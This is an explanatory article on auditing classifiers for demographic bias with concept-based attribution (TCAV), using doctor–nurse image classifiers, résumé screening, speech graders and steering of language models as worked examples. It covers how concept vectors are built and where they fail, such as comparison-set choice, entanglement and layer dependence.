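# Auditing a classifier for demographic bias with concept-based attribution

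## What a bias audit of this kind asks

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, or classes, such as "doctor" and "nurse" for photographs or "interview" and "reject" for job applications. Developers train it on labelled examples instead of writing the sorting rules by hand. It can learn any pattern that helps it match the labels, including patterns the developers would reject if they knew about them. If most of the doctors in the training photographs are men, the program may learn to treat signs of maleness as evidence for "doctor".

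A bias audit checks whether a trained classifier's output depends on a person's demographic group. One way to do this is concept-based attribution. The auditor collects examples of a demographic group, finds the pattern of activity inside the classifier that distinguishes them from other examples, and measures how the output changes as that pattern grows stronger. The best-known method of this kind is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which a team at Google developed.

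### A classifier that tells doctors from nurses

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a biased classifier. The researchers took VGG-16, an image classifier already trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and trained it further to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. It did well on other images from the search engine but got only 82% right at test time, labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results used for training, 78% of the doctor pictures showed men and 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the size of each class the same, the retrained classifier got 90% right on a more balanced test set.

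VGG-16 is a neural network, a long calculation arranged in layers. It takes in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to it. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a neuron with a weighted sum of −2.0 sends about 0.12 to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for one input are called its activations. Some layers in ResNet-50, another common image network, produce up to 800,000 of them (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, *Deep Concept Removal*, 2023). Training sets the weights, and nobody assigns a meaning to any single activation.

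At the end of the calculation, the network produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If a two-class network produces a logit of 2.0 for "doctor" and 1.0 for "nurse", "doctor" gets a probability of about 73%.

Suppose someone raises a single activation in a layer by 0.01, leaves the rest of the layer unchanged, and the doctor logit goes up by 0.03. The rate of change is 3. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for each activation in the layer (strictly, for vanishingly small changes), and it differs from photograph to photograph. An auditor can also use it to calculate how fast the logit would change if many activations moved together in fixed proportions, that is, along a direction. Concept-based attribution uses this rate. If a direction in a layer stands for "male", the rate at which the doctor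 logit changes along it is a candidate measure of how much the prediction depends on maleness at that layer.

### Unequal outcomes

Gender is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which a decision should normally not depend. Other common examples are sex, race, age and national origin. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) also lists income, sexual orientation, ability and political or religious belief, but this is one company's policy, and legally protected characteristics vary by country.

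Bias checks ordinarily look for outcome disparities, which are differences between groups in error rates or in the share of favourable decisions. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, deliberately created such a disparity by training five versions of the AlexNet network on photographs of doctors and nurses, varying the mix of men and women in each occupation. The version trained only on male doctors and female nurses correctly classified 77.5% to 81% of images of those two groups, but only 57% to 63% of images of female doctors and male nurses. With an even mix, accuracy was between 72% and 82% for all four groups. Overall accuracy can hide this disparity. On test images with the same skew as its training images, the skewed version scored 79.3%, slightly ahead of the 77.8% for the evenly trained one, so a developer who looked only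 at overall accuracy would have preferred it.

Tong and Kagal built in their gap, so they knew its source. An auditor of someone else's classifier sees only the gap, which several mechanisms could have produced. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analyze the possibilities mathematically in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. In one case, the groups differ only in the distribution of their input features. The features have the same relation to the right answer in every group, so knowing the group as well as the features adds no information about the answer. Even the best possible predictor will then generally have different error rates for different groups.

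Suppose the photographers who took the hospital pictures tended to show male doctors with a visible stethoscope and female doctors without one. A classifier that relied only on stethoscopes would miss more of the female doctors, even though it did not use gender. A classifier can also rely on gender and another cue in ways that cancel out in a particular test set, so that it shows no gap. Pfohl and colleagues therefore treat equal performance as an unreliable measure of fairness when the data reflect real disparities. They add that when the data are also unrepresentative, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how the distortion arose.

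Outcome disparities still matter, because a female doctor classified as a nurse has the wrong label whatever the mechanism. But a developer who wants to repair the classifier, or a regulator who wants to know whether it relied on gender, needs evidence about how the classifier computed its output from the input.

### Why pixels and words are not enough

One natural source of such evidence is attribution to input features, which scores each pixel or word by its influence on the prediction. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, gives rough scores for regions of an image. It uses a late layer whose activations still form grids that match the layout of the picture. For each grid, it averages the gradient of the doctor logit into a single weight. It then adds the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heat map that can be laid over the photograph.

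On the doctor–nurse classifier, the heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The maps don't label concepts, so the researchers had to infer that the classifier was using gender. The skew they then found in the training images made this plausible, but a highlighted face could equally reflect age, skin colour or expression. Tong and Kagal sorted heat maps by hand and had to decide case by case what counted as a sign of gender. They associated hijabs with women, for example, and surgical caps with both sexes.

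Gender also has no fixed place in a photograph, which is a more basic problem than blurry maps. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell pictures labelled "female" from pictures labelled "male" in COCO, a standard image collection, after removing more and more of the content. The labels record how other people perceived the person in the picture, not how that person identifies. The researchers scored each network by AUC, the chance that it rates a random "female" picture as more likely to be "female" than a random "male" picture, which is 50% for guessing.

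| What the network received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person's silhouette only | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The picture's average red, green and blue | 58.0% |

Three colour averages carry some information about gender, probably because many of the men stand on grassy sports fields while many of the women appear in close-up. An auditor could not isolate the "gender pixels" in such a picture, because the clues are spread across the clothes, pose, framing and scenery.

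Text classifiers have the same problem. The Alan Turing Institute's *Concept Activation Vectors* page suggests testing whether gender-associated names, prestigious universities and employment gaps influence a résumé-screening program. Word-by-word attribution would score a first name, a women's football club and two years out of work separately. Someone would still have to decide which of these relate to gender and how to combine their scores.

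### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that the user should name the idea first and define it by examples. Besides the mismatch between pixels and ideas, they objected that a heat map covers only one picture, so someone must look through many maps to support a claim about a whole class, and that the user can't control which ideas the map picks up. Been Kim, the paper's first author, told Quanta Magazine (*A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, 2019) that people describe a picture as a dog with puffy hair and do not recite the colour values of its pixels.

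To test whether "doctor" depends on maleness, an auditor gathers two sets of examples. The concept set represents the idea, in this case with photographs of men. The comparison set can be random photographs or photographs of women. The network processes both sets, and at a chosen layer the auditor finds the direction in the activations that points from the comparison set towards the concept set. This direction is the concept vector, which Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector.

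The next step is to use the gradient to compute the conceptual sensitivity for each photograph of a doctor. This is the rate at which the doctor logit changes as the activations move along the concept vector. The TCAV score is the share of those photographs with positive sensitivity, not the share of the decision that the concept accounts for. A score of 0.9 therefore means that moving the activations slightly towards "male" would raise the doctor logit for nine in ten of the photographs.

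Even two random sets of photographs will yield a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random comparison sets, typically 500 times, and discard a concept whose scores do not differ consistently from 0.5. The method does not require retraining the classifier. The concept can fall outside the classifier's own classes, but the user has to be able to show it in the classifier's medium. Kim gives love as an example of a concept that would be very hard to express in images.

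Kim and colleagues applied the method to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers. Both were sensitive to race and gender, although neither had these among its classes. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". A racial group was relevant to the class "ping-pong ball", especially in layers near the output.

The ping-pong result quantified a pattern that Stock and Cisse (2017) had already noticed by eye in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*. They searched for bias by making small alterations to images, designed to change the predicted class, and separating the images that kept their class from those that lost it at the first step. The images that kept their class show what the network treats as typical. For "basketball", about 53% of the training images included a black person and 55% a white person, but among the typical images the figures were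 78% and 44%. Stock and Cisse mention only briefly, without a count, that the network very often labeled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as ping-pong balls.

The red clothing complicates the later finding. If the pictures that triggered the "ping-pong ball" label combined a racial group with a colour, a high TCAV score for the racial group doesn't show how much the colour contributed to the label. Nobody knew independently how far GoogLeNet or Inception V3 relied on race or gender, so there was no known answer to check the "apron" and "ping-pong ball" scores against.

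Google presented the method to a wider public at its developer conference in May 2019, with doctors as the example. Pichai (2019), in *At I/O '19*, wrote that TCAV "could reveal" whether a model had mistakenly treated being male as an important characteristic of a doctor. Firstpost reported that the factors in the demonstration were white coat, stethoscope and male. The example was hypothetical, since in The Singju Post's transcript Pichai asks the audience to suppose that someone had trained a classifier on pictures of mostly male doctors, and he gives no measurement. Klochkov and colleagues later cited the keynote as a study in which TCAV identified gender as a factor in telling nurses from doctors, which is more than Pichai claimed.

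### The audit as an argument

A TCAV score is a number about one class, one concept vector and one layer. "This classifier wrongly depends on gender" is a much larger claim, and an auditor needs six premises to get there. For the doctor–nurse classifier they are these:

1. The examples pick out the group. The concept set and the comparison set should differ in gender and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Tong and Kagal warn that a set of pictures of men may also be a set of pictures of white shirts and offices.

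2. The network encodes the group. Someone who read only the activations at the layer in question could tell the men from the women. TCAV assumes, in addition, that a single straight direction captures the difference.

3. The prediction responds to the group more than chance would explain. A network can carry information that its output never uses, so the doctor logit has to rise along the concept vector, and do so more consistently than it would along vectors made from random photographs.

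4. The finding is not an artefact of one layer. The Alan Turing Institute cautions that results depend heavily on which layer the auditor examines. Someone who tries a dozen layers and reports the highest score has shown very little.

5. Changing the attribute would change the prediction. The concept vector describes activity inside the network, while the accusation concerns people: the same doctor, in the same coat and the same corridor, would get a different result if she were a man.

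6. The dependence is unjustified. No measurement of the network can establish this. A program that estimates the risk of a disease may have good reason to take sex into account, whereas being a man is no part of being a doctor.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If any one is false, the argument no longer supports the charge of bias, though the classifier might still be biased and other evidence could show it. A high TCAV score that survives the comparison with random photographs most directly supports the premise that the prediction responds to the concept vector, and the auditor has to support the other premises separately. Even an auditor who is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 53% sure of all six.

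## Defining a demographic group by examples

An auditor who tests for gender gives the network examples of men rather than a definition of "man". The concept vector points towards whatever is more common in the concept set than in the comparison set, which may be men but may also be suits, grey hair or simply people.

### Images, text and speech

Kim and colleagues took some of their concept sets from an image search engine and others from labelled collections. With only 30 pictures per concept, they found that arms mattered more than other concepts to the class "dumbbell". For gender and other protected groups, they point to existing collections of labelled faces. Using such a collection saves work, but its pictures may not look much like the hospital scenes that a doctor–nurse classifier sorts.

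Text allows closer control because an auditor can keep a template sentence fixed and change only the group word, as in "a black man" and "a white man". First names can also indicate a group, but less explicitly. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) took US baby-name records, dropped names with fewer than 2,500 bearers and sorted the rest into 11 bins by the share of each name's bearers who were girls.

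The researchers built a vector for race from dialect, by contrasting sentences in African American Language, some of them from Twitter, with versions in "White Mainstream English". The pairs keep the content roughly constant, but dialect is only a stand-in for race, since many black Americans do not write this way. The researchers also found that the language models associated many sentences with a group other than the labeled one.

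The gender sentences came from ChatGPT and reflected common stereotypes and traits so that the vector would cover a model's implicit associations as well as pronouns. Including stereotypes and traits makes a strong response to the vector harder to interpret, because the model may be responding to gender itself or to a trait such as gentleness in people of any gender.

The way a test represents a demographic group can reverse its result. Cyberey and colleagues ran a mock trial in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. Saul-7B, a language model for legal text, chose conviction 2.9 percentage points more often for speakers of African American Language than for speakers of mainstream English. When the prompt explicitly stated the defendant's race, the same model chose conviction 14.7 percentage points less often for black defendants than for white ones. This test compared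 outputs without using a concept vector, but an auditor who builds a vector for race must also choose how the examples indicate race.

*Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) describes an automatic way to collect text examples. A program splits the Wikipedia article on a concept into sentences, discards very short and very long ones, and draws comparison sentences at random from a pool of more than 25,000 articles. It usually collects 200 sentences for the concept and 200 for comparison. For a demographic group, this would mostly collect sentences about the group, such as its history and population figures, whereas a program that screens job applications reads sentences written by the group's members.

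For speech, the examples can be speakers. In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) examined two programs that grade spoken English. They defined each concept by a yes-or-no label on 1,657 people who had taken a business English test. Their gender sets held 643 women and 613 men. Because 135 people spoke Dutch as a first language and 1,522 did not, they weighted the two groups equally when computing that concept's vector.

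### Random inputs or another group

Suppose a layer has just two activations. One rises when a picture contains a person, and the other is positive for men and negative for women. Photographs of men average (10, 4), photographs of women average (10, −4), and random photographs, most of which show no people, average (2, 0). Kim and colleagues train a simple classifier to separate a group's example photographs from random ones, but subtracting the averages is easier to follow and shows the same problem.

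Men minus random photographs gives (8, 4), and women minus random photographs gives (8, −4). Both directions mostly represent "person", while men minus women gives (0, 8), which represents only gender. Suppose the doctor logit rises with the presence of a person and does not depend on gender. Moving along either vector made with random photographs then raises the logit for every picture, so "male" and "female" both get a TCAV score of 1.0. Only the vector that contrasts men with women shows that gender has no effect.

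Kim and colleagues call this last kind of vector a relative concept vector. They introduced it because related ideas, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to produce overlapping vectors. With three or more related ideas, they contrast each one with all the others pooled, for example stripes with dots and mesh. Their findings on "apron" and "ping-pong ball" came from relative vectors.

A charge of discrimination usually concerns one group's treatment compared with another's, so the relative vector is the natural choice. However, it cannot distinguish a preference for men from a penalty for women, because the logit rises in the same direction in both cases. Random photographs are also more practical, since an auditor can draw hundreds of new random sets for the significance test, while suitable photographs of a particular group may be scarce.

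Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, show how much the comparison set can matter. They trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested it with features that experts had labelled in another image collection, such as regular or irregular vascular structures. Each concept set had 70 images. With random skin images as the comparison set, the simple classifiers behind the vectors were only 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the researchers instead used images in which the experts had marked the feature as absent.

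The new vectors had a different fault. The vector for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, although the two should point in different directions. Their cosine similarity was 0.11, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they are opposite. The "regular" vector had zero or negative similarity with every other concept. The pattern disappeared with random comparison images. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the opposites looked alike because they shared a comparison set. The same thing happens in the two-activation example, where "men" and "women" have a similarity of 0.6 when the auditor contrasts both with random photographs.

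Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither version of the medical vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores, but the scores themselves showed few signs of a problem. The irregular features scored high for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the medical concepts had consistent scores across layers. An auditor who checked only whether the results were plausible would have accepted them.

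### When the examples share a second idea

Contrasting men with women removes "person" from the vector, but not the white shirts and offices that Tong and Kagal warned about. If more of the men than the women are in offices, the vector will point partly towards offices. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement, meaning that a concept vector also represents a concept other than the one it is named after.

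Their definition uses the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when an input's activations lie far along the vector. The vector for "red" is entangled with "triangle" if

**v**(red) · **a**(triangle) > **v**(red) · **a**(no triangle)

for every example in the triangle concept set and every example in its comparison set. In other words, the "red" vector would also work as a triangle detector. This is a strict standard, since a single exception breaks it. In practice the researchers looked at how similar the vectors were and how far the dot products overlapped.

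To test the effect on TCAV scores, they created Elements, a collection of artificial images. In the simple version, each image contains four objects, and each object has one of three colours, four shapes and three textures. The researchers trained a separate network on each of three variants:

| Variant | Link between red and triangle | Similarity of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: all combinations equally likely | No positive association |
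| 2 | Every red object is a triangle, but triangles can have other colours | Small and positive |
| 3 | Every red object is a triangle and every triangle is red | Close to the similarity of "red" with itself |

Nicolson and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles" in the first two variants. The label depends only on stripes and triangles, so colour should not matter. In the first variant, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. In the second, "red" scored high too. The network correctly classified all 2,374 images with striped triangles in the 5,000-image test set. They therefore think it unlikely that the network used red, and they attribute the high score to entanglement.

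This explanation is plausible because of how the concept sets were built. Each "red" example contains four red objects in combinations that occur in the training data, which in the second variant means four red triangles. The network received pictures of red triangles labelled "red", just as an auditor might supply pictures of men in offices labelled "men". Even a slight tilt of the concept direction towards "triangle" can produce a high TCAV score, because the score counts only whether each sensitivity is positive. If redness has no effect on the logit, the tilt alone determines whether the sensitivity is positive.

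The error count does not quite establish that the network did not use colour, however, because every red striped shape in the second variant is a triangle. A network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle and still classify every striped triangle correctly. A better test would be to show it red striped squares, which it had never seen in training. The experiment does establish that "red" can score high for a class whose label does not depend on colour. An auditor of a real classifier has the same difficulty with less information, because nobody has written down the rule that the network should follow.

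Many concepts occur together in real data. Nicolson and colleagues found that, in ordinary photographs, the vector for "sidewalk" resembled the one for "hedge" because many of the hedges in the concept set stood beside a path or road. A vector can also encode an object's position in the frame. When all the striped objects in a concept set were on the left, the vector represented "stripes on the left". Similarly, if most portraits of women were close-ups and the men appeared at a distance, the vector for "women" could also encode close-up framing.

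In the speech data, the examples that define a group may also differ from the rest in English ability. Human examiners gave the Dutch speakers an average of 4.46 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 3.64 for everyone else. A "Dutch" vector may therefore also represent English proficiency, and a grader that is sensitive to it might be scoring ability correctly. This is why Labroo and colleagues read each group's result alongside its score gap. Ability was less of a concern for gender, since women and men both averaged 3.69, though they could still differ in vocabulary or topic.

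### Groups that do not divide neatly in two

Sometimes the data have no demographic labels. Labroo and colleagues used a second collection of speech from English learners that did not record gender, so they inferred it with a voice classifier. They did not infer other characteristics because no existing tool was reliable enough. Inferred labels define the concept as "sounds female to this classifier". If the voice classifier relies heavily on pitch, it will label women with low voices as men, and the concept vector will be skewed towards pitch. The voice classifier may therefore need its own audit, because its errors carry over into this one.

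*Beyond Genre* (2025), a study of bias in music models, uses "female vocals" as a proxy for the singer's gender. The "male vocals" concept gave largely the reverse results, as one would expect if the two vectors point in opposite directions. Most protected attributes are harder to reduce to two opposites. Labroo and colleagues divided age at 30, which groups 31-year-olds with 60-year-olds. For the "ping-pong ball" class, Kim and colleagues used four categories (Latino, East Asian, African and Caucasian), which allow six pairwise contrasts or four contrasts between one group and the rest.

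A vector found by contrasting a group with everyone else depends on who the others are. If 80% of them are white, the East Asian vector will mainly separate East Asian from white people and may be of little use for comparing how the classifier treats East Asian and black people. The categories also affect one another's vectors. In the Elements images, the vector for "red" pointed away from "blue" and "green", so it represented "not blue" and "not green" as well as "red". This effect was weaker in a version with six colours. An auditor who merges or splits racial categories may therefore change the vectors even for groups whose examples stay the same.

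Intersections of demographic groups are harder still. Popoola and Sheppard's survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites an earlier test of commercial face-analysis systems. Error rates were up to 34 percentage points higher for women with darker skin than for men with lighter skin, a gap that separate checks of gender and skin colour would have missed.

An auditor who suspects bias against older women can collect pictures of them and contrast these with pictures of older men, which isolates gender at that age, or of younger women, which isolates age. Another option is to keep the ordinary gender vector and compute its TCAV score separately for pictures of older and younger people. Adding a vector for "woman" to a vector for "older" does not capture an effect specific to being both, because for any one photograph the conceptual sensitivity to the sum is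 the sum of the two sensitivities.

Combining attributes quickly reduces the number of examples. Labroo and colleagues had 97 Japanese speakers. If their gender and age mix matched that of the whole collection, only about 22 would be women over 30.

Some demographic categories are disputed. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that treating gender and race as two-ended scales grossly oversimplifies them, and say they did so because of the available data and the need for a single direction. A vector made from labels of perceived gender in photographs, like those in COCO, does not show how the classifier treats people who identify as women but whom the labellers took for men.

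A sample can be uneven even when its labels are undisputed. Popoola and Sheppard argue that concepts drawn from a majority population may represent minorities badly. In medical imaging, for example, a vector built mostly from images of majority-group patients may be less meaningful for patients whose bodies differ from theirs. They report no experiment, but the argument follows from how the vector is made. It reflects the average difference between two sets, and a small minority has little effect on an average. Tong and Kagal encountered a related problem with gender images that showed mostly white people. A "woman" vector built from such images might describe white women well but black women poorly, and the audit could then miss a bias that affects only black women.

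### Concept vectors from text and generated images

Several newer methods avoid collecting examples by hand. Most rely on a vision-language model such as CLIP, which converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that are similar when the picture matches the phrase. In *Text2Concept* (2023), Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues passed the same ImageNet photographs through CLIP and an ordinary image network, then fitted a linear formula to convert the network's activations into CLIP's numbers. After that, any phrase could serve as a concept without further training. They used phrases to predict 28 labelled attributes in another image collection, with an average AUC of 80%.

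TCAV needs a direction in the classifier's own layer, and Moayeri and colleagues found that translating from CLIP back to the classifier worked less well. *LG-CAV* (2024) learns a direction in that layer directly. A vision-language model scores a common pool of pictures for how well each matches a phrase, and the method adjusts a vector until its scores for those pictures are similar to the vision-language model's. *CE-FAM* (2025) also links a classifier to CLIP, but combines activations from several layers.

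These methods let an auditor test many concepts with little effort and without searching for pictures, but they make the definition of the group depend on another model. If CLIP has learned from captions to associate "woman" with kitchens, a vector built from the word "woman" may also encode that association, and the auditor has no concept set to inspect for the problem. Models that label pictures create a similar dependence. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which is about classifiers built around named concepts rather than bias audits, uses an object detector to decide which concepts from a text list appear in each training image.

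Image generators offer more control over what varies. *Language-Informed Visual Concept Learning* (2023) trained concept models entirely on generated pictures, using prompts such as "a red apple" that systematically combined categories and colours. An auditor could in principle request men and women in the same coat and corridor, which would remove the correlation between men and offices. The study covered fruit, figurines, furniture, art and clothing, so it does not show whether this works for people. A generator might still give the women longer hair, younger faces or warmer smiles, so the auditor would have to check the pictures for such differences.

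### Checking the sets

The easiest check is to compare concept vectors with one another. For example, an auditor can build vectors for offices, white shirts and age, and compute the similarity of each with "male". Opposite concepts should have negative similarity, and unrelated concepts should have similarity near zero. A high value is a clear warning, but a low one is only mildly reassuring, because the second Elements variant showed only a small similarity between "red" and "triangle" and still produced the suspicious score. The check also covers only the concepts the auditor thought to include.

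Sorting inputs by their similarity to a concept vector can reveal associations that nobody listed. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector. The top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector also encoded business suits. When they ranked neckties by a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women. An auditor of the doctor–nurse classifier could rank photographs of empty rooms by their similarity to the "male" vector. If offices came first, the vector would encode more than gender.

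Sorting also works for text. Cyberey and colleagues measured how far each first name lay along their gender vectors and compared this with the share of people with that name who are girls. The correlation was between 0.70 and 0.82 in the four language models they tested. This is good evidence that the vectors encode gender, but it doesn't rule out that they encode other things too.

A more demanding check is to rebuild the concept from a different source. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) did this for a scene classifier, computing vectors for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box", from each of two standard image collections. The vectors identified their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92% in one collection and 88% in the other. Yet the average similarity between two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1, close to that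 of two random directions. One possible reason is that the collections have different contents. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the pictures in one and 0.5% in the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the classifier's training data.

Their concepts were objects and parts of objects, and demographic vectors may be more stable. Cyberey and colleagues replaced their dialect sentences with texts people wrote from the perspective of either their own racial identity or another. They then added each version of the race vector to the models' activations during the mock trial, a technique called steering. The scores below are the percentage-point change in conviction rate per unit of steering towards "black".

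| Language model | Similarity of the two vectors | Score with dialect vector | Score with identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.70 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 0.58 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The effect had the same direction in all four models and a similar size in three. For the fourth, Saul-7B, the dialect vector gave a score more than four times as high as the other vector did. Cyberey and colleagues think this is probably because the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales. Nicolson and colleagues likewise found that TCAV scores can change from layer to layer. On this evidence, an auditor could report that steering towards "black" raised Saul-7B's conviction rate, but not by how much.

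Finally, the auditor can keep the concept set and change the comparison set. For the doctor–nurse classifier, the auditor can compare men with random photographs, women with random photographs, and men with women in similar settings. If the doctor logit rises along both vectors made with random photographs but doesn't respond consistently to the contrast between men and women, the classifier is probably responding to the presence of a person. If the logit responds to the contrast between men and women in general but not when both are in the same offices, the classifier is more likely responding to the office than to gender.

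## Whether the network encodes the group

After choosing photographs of women and men, an auditor checks whether the network encodes gender, meaning that someone could infer it from a layer's activations. A network may encode gender without using it, because activations preserve much of what is in a picture. If the early layers of a doctor–nurse classifier preserve hair length, they contain information about gender whether or not the doctor logit depends on it. But if nobody can infer gender from a layer's activations, a gender vector for that layer means little, and so does any score that relies on it.

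### Two ways to compute the concept vector

Suppose a layer has two activations. Two photographs of women produce (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two photographs of men produce (0, 1) and (2, 1). The auditor wants a vector for "female", so the photographs of women are the concept set and the photographs of men are the comparison set.

The simplest method is to subtract one group's average from the other's. The women average (4, 5) and the men average (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one.

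Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and labels a photograph "female" if the total exceeds a threshold. The points where the total equals the threshold form a boundary, which is a line for two activations and a hyperplane for many. The total is constant along this boundary, so the vector of weights is at right angles to it. This vector, which points towards the "female" side, is the concept vector.

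Many lines separate these four photographs. A maximum-margin classifier, a common choice, picks the line with the widest empty strip around it. Here the width depends on the closest woman and man, (3, 5) and (2, 1). They differ by (1, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, √17 or about 4.12, gives a vector of length one, about (0.24, 0.97).

The same four photographs have therefore produced two "female" directions, 23 degrees apart. The table shows how far along each one the photographs lie.

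| Concept vector | Women | Men | Gap between closest woman and man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (0.6, 0.8) | 5.8 and 7.0 | 0.8 and 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Maximum margin (0.24, 0.97) | 5.6 and 6.1 | 1.0 and 1.5 | 4.1 |

Both vectors separate the women from the men perfectly, so we can't choose between them by their accuracy on these photographs. They have different weaknesses because the maximum-margin vector depends only on the two closest photographs, while the difference of means depends on all of them. If the second woman moved from (5, 5) to (50, 5), the maximum-margin vector would stay the same, but the difference of means would change to about (0.99, 0.15).

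### Why a classifier's weights can point the wrong way

In the example, the first activation differs by 3 between the average woman and the average man, but it also varies by 2 within each group. The second activation differs by 4 between the groups and does not vary within them. The second predicts gender more reliably, so the maximum-margin classifier weights it four times as heavily as the first. However, an accurate description of how women's activations differ from men's would weight the second only 4/3 times as heavily.

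Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that this mismatch is a general fault of concept vectors taken from classifiers. In one of their examples, a concept raises the first of two activations and leaves the second alone, so its true direction is (1, 0). Noise pushes both activations up or down together. A classifier can cancel some of this noise by subtracting part of the second activation from the first, so it gives the second a negative weight even though the concept doesn't affect it. If the shared noise runs at 45 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, and each activation also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the weights that cancel the most noise are (1, −0.67), which is 34 degrees from the true direction. An auditor who used this vector would count a response to the second activation as a response to the concept.

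The scale of the activations can also make the weights misleading. If one activation becomes 1,000 times larger, logistic regression, another common linear classifier, gives it a weight 1,000 times smaller to keep the total the same. The weight shrinks even though the difference it is supposed to describe, between the groups in that activation, has grown 1,000-fold.

The remedy that Pahde and colleagues propose is to reverse the prediction. A classifier predicts the label from the activations, whereas their pattern-based vector predicts each activation from the label. Its entry for an activation *a*, given the label *t*, is the slope of an ordinary regression line:

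covariance(*a*, *t*) / variance(*t*)

With two groups, this works out to be exactly the difference of means, so the sophisticated remedy is also the simplest method.

The idea comes from neuroimaging, where researchers had the same problem with programs that decode brain signals. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* describes a conversion by Haufe and colleagues that multiplies a decoder's weights by the covariance matrix of the signals. In the example of the four photographs, the variances of the two activations are 3.25 and 4, and their covariance is 3, so the conversion changes the weights from (1, 4) to (15.25, 19). Scaled to length one, this is (0.63, 0.78), which is less than two degrees from the difference of means.

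Pahde and colleagues tested whether the difference of means or the classifier vector is closer to a concept's true direction. To find the true direction, they made pairs of images that differed only in the concept and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The concepts were a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, and body parts of computer-generated birds. The difference of means was closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and for all three kinds of image. The classifier vectors were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

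They then used the vectors to repair networks they had trained on images in which the timestamp or the brightness was a clue to the class. They trained these networks further with a penalty for sensitivity to the vector, and did the same for band-aids, which appear in some real skin photographs. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy on test images that all contained the misleading feature.

| Misleading feature | No correction | Maximum-margin vector | Difference of means |
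|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness in X-rays | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| Timestamp on skin photographs | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| Band-aid in skin photographs | 75% | 78% | 79% |

The large gain for timestamps did not appear in every network. In a vision transformer, a logistic-regression vector reached 72% and the difference of means reached 73%. So an auditor can expect the choice of vector to matter a great deal in some networks and hardly at all in others.

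A timestamp is also easier to isolate than gender, because a researcher can add it to a photograph without changing anything else. The difference of means averages out variation unrelated to gender but keeps anything correlated with it, such as close-up framing. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work, so their remedy does not solve entanglement.

Using the difference of means does help with random labelling errors. If some photographs of women are labelled "men" by random mistake, the two averages move closer together, but the line between them keeps its direction. When Pahde and colleagues added false labels to the timestamp data, the classifier vectors quickly became less accurate, while the difference of means stayed accurate. Systematic errors, such as those of a voice classifier that relies on pitch, would still change the vector's direction.

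### Testing whether the group is readable

Accuracy is the natural test of whether the network encodes the group, though it is a poor guide to direction. The auditor has to measure it on held-out examples, which were not used to compute the vector. With 60 photographs and hundreds of thousands of activations, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the labels are random. On held-out photographs, a classifier trained on random labels would be right about half the time.

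When groups differ in size, the auditor also needs balanced accuracy, which is the average of each group's accuracy. Only about 8% of the speakers in Labroo and colleagues' English test had Dutch as a first language. A program that labelled everyone "not Dutch" would be about 92% accurate, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

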